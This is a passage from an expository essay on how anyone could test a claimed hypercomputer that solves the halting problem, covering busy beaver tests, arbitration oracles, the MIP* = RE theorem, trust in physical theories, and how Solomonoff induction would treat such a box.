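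The seller also needs only the answers that buyers can check. In 2004 the logician Harvey Friedman told a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics a story about aliens whose box solves the halting problem for short programs. In *Re: Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2004) added rival aliens who warn that the first ones have been monitoring human mathematics and have stored every correct answer that humans could verify.

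In *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, a post about Davis's essay of the same name, Chow (2004) worries that the objection would also apply to ordinary computers, since finitely many tests can't show that one would multiply every pair of numbers correctly. But the cases differ because engineers can open an ordinary computer and study its circuits and programs, which they can't do with a sealed box. Anyone can also check any product by a routine method, so a wrong one can always be discovered, whereas no routine method can check every answer about halting.

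Davis left open the possibility of hypercomputers. In *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation* (2004), he recalled writing in 1958 that nobody could rule out being presented with such a device some day. But he thought that supporters of hypercomputation carried a heavy burden of proof, and that a device nobody could check would be of doubtful use.

### Which mistakes can a buyer catch?

Running a program will eventually show that the device was wrong to answer "never halts", but it can't show that the device was wrong to answer "halts", because the program might still stop later. To show that the program never stops, the buyer needs a proof, and no consistent set of axioms that a program can list is enough to prove this for every program that runs forever.

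The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, provides a good set of test questions. The problem is to find the most steps a Turing machine with a given number of states can run before it halts, if it uses two symbols and starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that this is the maximum for five states.

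A five-state machine's table has ten entries. Each entry either halts the machine or gives one of 20 combinations of a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so there are 21¹⁰ (about 17 trillion) such machines. A buyer can find out whether any one of them halts and compare the device's answer, which can expose both false claims that a machine halts and false claims that it runs forever.

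Passing this test would prove very little, because a laptop can pass it too. The laptop runs each machine for up to 47,176,870 steps, which takes less than a second, and displays "never halts" if the machine is still going. The programmer only needs to know that number, which has 26 binary digits.

The same trick works for any fixed number of states, although the number to store may be extremely large. Taranovsky (2004) concludes in *Re: On Hypercomputation* that a box restricted to programs below some size is compatible with the physical Church-Turing thesis. An ordinary program could do the same job if it contained the longest-running halting program below that size.

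Running a program can expose a false "never halts" answer only if the program halts soon enough for someone to see it. In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state Turing machine that has been proved to halt, but only after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. If the box displayed "never halts" for this machine, only a proof could expose the mistake, because no computer could run the machine long enough to see it halt.

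### Answers that name a number

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor looked for a version of the seller's claim that is at least falsifiable, meaning that if the claim is false, some finite test can show it. The ordinary claim is not falsifiable because the buyer may never be able to show that a "halts" answer is wrong. Taylor therefore considered a box that either displays "never halts" or gives a number of steps within which the program halts. The buyer can expose a wrong number by running the program for that many steps, as with Kelly and Schulte's theory of halting times.

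Taylor extended the idea to harder questions by turning the test into a game. One such question is whether a program halts on every possible input, which even an oracle for the halting problem cannot always settle. If the box answers yes, the buyer names an input, and the box must give a number of steps within which the program halts on it. If the box answers no, it must name an input on which the program runs forever, and the buyer runs the program on that input.

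The buyer can always refute a wrong answer, though it may take a great many inputs or a very long wait. If the box wrongly answers yes, there is an input on which the program never halts, and any number the box gives for it will be too small. If the box wrongly answers no, the program will halt on whatever input the box names. Questions with more layers, such as whether some setting makes a program halt on every input, take more moves but work the same way.

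Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on the theory of AI, objected that people and instruments take in only finitely many digits at a time, so the box might never finish sending its number, like the faulty instrument that clicks forever.

Neither waiting longer nor asking about the number of steps would solve this problem. Suppose a program q never halts, but Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove this. Then there is another number system, which logicians call a non-standard model, that satisfies all the axioms but in which q halts after a number of steps larger than every ordinary whole number. A box that answered according to such a model would display "halts" for q. If the buyer asked whether the number of steps was more than a billion, or any other ordinary whole number, the box would answer yes. It could also give any digit of the number on request without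 ever contradicting the axioms.

### Arbitration oracles

Taylor accepted the objection and replied with a box that gives only yes-or-no answers. This box, called an arbitration oracle, reads a program that prints either 0 or 1 if it halts. The oracle always answers 0 or 1. If the program halts, the oracle's answer must match what the program prints. If the program never halts, the oracle may give either answer.

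The claim that a box is an arbitration oracle is falsifiable, because the box can be wrong only about a program that halts, and running that program reveals the mistake.

No program can do what an arbitration oracle does. Suppose a program O could, and write another program, N, that works as follows:

1. N obtains a copy of its own text, which a program can always do by a standard trick.
2. N runs O on this text.
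3. N prints 1 if O answers 0, and 0 if O answers 1.

O always answers, so N always halts. But if O answers 0, then N prints 1 and O should have answered 1, and if O answers 1, then N prints 0. O is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

This seems to conflict with Kelly and Schulte's theorem, which implies that if a computer can refute a theory that fixes every answer in a series of yes-or-no questions, then the answers are computable. The theorem doesn't apply to arbitration oracles because their definition leaves some answers open. Many different boxes would fit the definition, and none of them is computable. A buyer can therefore test a claim that implies non-computability, as long as the claim doesn't specify every answer the box will give.

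An arbitration oracle is weaker than a halting oracle. Anyone with a halting oracle can do an arbitration oracle's task by checking whether a program halts, then running it if it does and answering 0 if it doesn't. But some arbitration oracles can't be used to solve the halting problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had earlier called the same task the "consistent guessing problem".

Taylor also argues that nothing stronger is falsifiable by an observer who reasons in Peano arithmetic. Suppose a dishonest seller owns only an arbitration oracle but advertises a halting oracle. The seller takes the axioms of Peano arithmetic, adds one stating that the box answers every halting question correctly, and goes through every statement in this language. For each statement, a program searches for a proof or a disproof from the axioms and everything accepted so far, and prints 1 if it finds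 a proof and 0 if it finds a disproof. The arbitration oracle answers 1 or 0 for this program, and the seller accepts the statement if the answer is 1 and its negation if the answer is 0.

The oracle has to answer 1 if a proof exists and 0 if a disproof exists, so as long as the original axioms are consistent, the seller never accepts anything that contradicts them. The list eventually reaches the statement "the box answers that program 5 halts", and the seller programs the box to match the verdict. The finished box may be wrong about some programs that run forever, but a buyer who uses only Peano arithmetic can never prove this. The same method can fake any other property of a box that can be expressed in the language of arithmetic, as long as the axioms are consistent with some box having that property.

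A buyer could use stronger axioms, such as those of set theory, to prove that more programs never halt, but the seller could start from those axioms too. So for any list of axioms fixed in advance, someone with an arbitration oracle could make a perfect fake, though a buyer who later found convincing new axioms might expose it. The deceived buyer would still own a non-computable device, but no finite test could show even that, because a table of stored answers can pass for an arbitration oracle as easily as for a halting oracle.

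### Tests in practice

In *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) look for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One example is whether two networks of dots and lines have the same shape. If the box answers yes, it can show how the dots match up. If it answers no, the buyer secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the labels on its dots, shows the box the result and asks which network it came from. If the networks actually have the same shape, the box can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

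Longer interrogations of this kind can check answers to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. But all these problems are computable.

Leitsch and colleagues also prove that a correct "halts" from the box may have no proof short enough for anyone to read. Suppose a computable rule gave, for every program that halts, an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof that it halts. A computer could then check every possible proof up to that length and decide whether the program halts. No computer can do this for every program, so no such rule exists.

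One proposed test is to give the box programs that the examiners have already proved either halt or run forever. A single wrong answer would disprove the seller's claim. If every answer was right and the box took no longer over programs with difficult proofs, it would seem to work differently from a program that searches for proofs. But a box that looked up stored answers in a table could also answer hard questions as quickly as easy ones. The test would be more convincing if the examiners had kept their proofs secret, since the seller would then have had to find the answers independently.

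In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved a theorem, known as MIP* = RE, that lets a buyer check "halts" answers by questioning two boxes that share entangled particles but cannot communicate. The buyer uses the program's text to generate a pair of random questions, one for each box, and a rule for judging the replies. If the program halts, suitable boxes can pass every time. If it never halts, the boxes have at most a 50% chance of passing each round, whatever is inside them, so their chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million.

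The time this test takes depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. In theory, the buyer could confirm in a reasonable time that a program halts, even if it would run for longer than the age of the universe. The boxes would need a great deal of entanglement, and no computable function of the program's length gives an upper limit on the amount. No such test can exist for the answer "never halts", because a program could then confirm those answers by searching through the boxes' possible strategies.

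A buyer could demand this test for every "halts" and keep running the programs that the boxes labelled "never halts". The buyer would then almost certainly find any mistake eventually. This would not be possible with a single sealed box, because the buyer relies on quantum theory to limit what the two boxes can do. If the seller had discovered new physics that let the boxes communicate, the boxes could pass the test for programs that never halt.

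### Trusting a theory

Several contributors to the 2004 debate thought that physics could justify trust in the device itself. Ord (2004) and Koskensilta (2004) describe how this might happen in separate replies, both titled *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*. Ord imagines that people have used and checked a machine's answers for a thousand years without finding an error, and that long-settled physics explains how it works. He sees no reason to distrust its answers merely because it uses an infinite process.

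Koskensilta imagines that physicists accept some theory, perhaps of quantum gravity, for ordinary reasons. Someone then notices that the theory predicts an apparatus that can decide whether all whole numbers have a given checkable property and produce a counterexample if they don't. Physicists test the apparatus on questions with known answers and then on open ones, until it produces a new counterexample that a computer can confirm. If the theory also explained why the apparatus worked, Koskensilta thinks that worrying about the finite number of experiments would be no more sensible than it is for quantum physics or general relativity.

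This seems right as a reply to the table objection. Every law of physics goes beyond the finite evidence for it, and a theory gives a reason to expect that unchecked cases will resemble checked ones. But it matters how far beyond the evidence the theory must extend. Davis, quoted in *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect*, held that such a device would require a revolutionary theory, which would be impossible to verify because of the limits of measurement. His point applies well to Ord and Kieu's coin, whose fiftieth digit matters as much as its first. A theory that physicists have confirmed to ten digits gives little assurance about the fiftieth.

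Taranovsky notes in *On Hypercomputation* that verifying the full claim also requires showing that the procedure works when the input is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. A theory that treats the universe as infinite might imply this, but nobody could test that part of the theory directly.

Davis himself gave some weight to explanation. In *Harvey Friedman's "hyperaliens"* (2004), he considers Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He believed he could write a Turing machine, short enough for the aliens' box, that halts only if the conjecture is false. If the box answered that the machine doesn't halt, he doubted that anyone would accept this as a proof unless the aliens explained how the box worked.

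In a harder case raised by Chow, someone asks the box about a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory with a very strong extra axiom, and the box answers that the program never halts. This could increase confidence in the axiom, in the physical theory behind the box, or in neither. The answer doesn't seem to establish either one, but someone who already trusted the box would have a reason to accept the axiom, and someone who already trusted the axiom would have slightly more reason to trust the box.

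Taranovsky expects convincing evidence to consist of many such links. He imagines a theory whose predictions depend on an analysis of infinite sets and keep proving correct. Together, the theory and the experiments would settle many mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, and the answers would fit with proofs that people could follow. Chow replied in *Re: On Hypercomputation* that ordinary computers and existing set theory already provide a coherent network of this kind. He is right about the mathematics, but his reply does not cover successful physical predictions that depend on it.

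If such predictions were non-computable, physicists could still test them to any accuracy, but no routine procedure would suffice because, as Geroch and Hartle argued, each level of precision would require new ideas. If a theory predicted their number K, for example, evidence for the theory would grow only as fast as mathematicians settled new cases of the halting problem.

Mike Stannett argued in 2003 that it is a fallacy to dismiss non-computable values because computable ones lie arbitrarily close to them. He also argued that no experiment could refute hypercomputation, and counted this in its favour. This second point seems neutral, since no finite set of results could establish hypercomputation without help from a theory, for the same reason that none could refute it.

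### How would Solomonoff induction treat the box?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting the next digit of any record. It uses every program whose output begins with the record so far and gives a program of ℓ binary digits the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra digit halves the weight. The probability that the next digit is 1 is the share of the total weight held by programs that print a 1 next. After a long run of 0s, for example, a short program that prints 0 forever usually has much more weight than a longer one that is about to switch to 1s.

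Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that if a computable process generates the record, including a random process with computable probabilities, Solomonoff prediction almost certainly becomes as accurate as possible in the long run. But the method is non-computable, so people and machines can only approximate it.

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines aliens offering a box that they say solves the halting problem. Human scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. The AI that protects Earth from fraud uses Solomonoff's method, which considers only computable hypotheses, so it gives the existence of such a box a probability of zero and attributes the sample's success to chance. Dai thinks this shows that the method does not fully capture how people learn from evidence, because enough evidence would persuade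 people that non-computable phenomena exist.

The AI is right that its method gives zero probability to the box being correct forever, but the method would not attribute the correct answers to chance. Suppose the box has correctly answered questions about the first million programs on a list. The method's hypotheses include a program that stores two numbers, the number of programs answered so far and how many of them halt. If the rest of that program takes 200 binary digits, its total length is about 240, so the method gave the million answers a probability of at least about 2⁻²⁴⁰. Chance would give them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Each time the method favours the wrong answer, the probability it gives to the whole record at least halves, so it can have been wrong at most about 240 times. For a billion answers, the limit rises only to about 260. The method would predict the box very well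 while treating it as an ordinary computer with a stored table, and it would replace the table whenever the table failed.

A real AI could not match this, because it would have to wait for the slowest of the million programs to halt. Its approximation would also have blind spots, because every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence, as Neth shows using an argument of Hilary Putnam's. A program can generate such a sequence by always choosing the digit to which the prior gives less probability. Different approximations can have different blind spots, and Neth shows that they might never agree, even given the same evidence.

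A real AI could still learn to use the box. It could adopt a computable hypothesis that treats the box's answers as coin tosses but predicts that no program labelled "never halts" will ever be seen to halt. The AI would then rely on the box without an explanation of why it worked. Kosoy recommends roughly this approach and sees no need for hypotheses that go further, because an observer with a computable mind can test only computable relations between the box's answers and other observations.

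Eliezer Yudkowsky defended Solomonoff's method on similar grounds in an exchange with Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The method is a weighted mixture of all computable predictors. If one of them has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the mixture gives the record at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that this predictor gives it. On a logarithmic score, where halving the probability loses one point, the mixture never falls more than 100 points behind that predictor, even if the record is non-computable.

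Dai replied that other ways of scoring give different results. Suppose someone with a hypercomputer always chooses the digit that Solomonoff's method considers less likely. The method is then wrong every time, while a program that always predicts 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky's limit still holds, because the method's probabilities get so close to 50% that its logarithmic score is hardly worse than that of random guessing. But Dai also pointed out that a good logarithmic score does not guarantee good decisions if a gambler faces bets with non-computable odds and enormous payoffs.

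One could widen the prior by adding the hypothesis that the box is always right, with an initial probability of, say, one in a million. Correct answers would then raise its odds, but slowly. Computable rivals can always match more answers by storing a larger count of halting programs, so n correct answers can multiply the odds by at most about n² times a large constant. Ten times as many answers raise this limit only a hundredfold, whereas each answer would double the odds if the only rival were a fair coin.

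Dai doubts that any widening could be complete. A prior based on machines with a halting oracle gives zero probability to a device that solves the halting problem for those machines. Dai had proposed weighting hypotheses by the length of their shortest description in set theory instead, but this gives zero probability to a device that can decide the truth of every statement of set theory. His more general argument is that, for any prior, an object can be described as "the first on this list to which the prior gives less than a certain extremely small probability". This description is short, so a prior that favoured everything with a short description should have given the object a higher probability.

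Kosoy's approach avoids this regress and should predict almost as well, at least by Yudkowsky's measure. But it doesn't include the belief that the box will be right about programs nobody ever checks, which is what the seller claimed. A physicist with a theory like the one Koskensilta imagines would have grounds for that belief, and could add this one hypothesis without needing a prior that covers every conceivable device.
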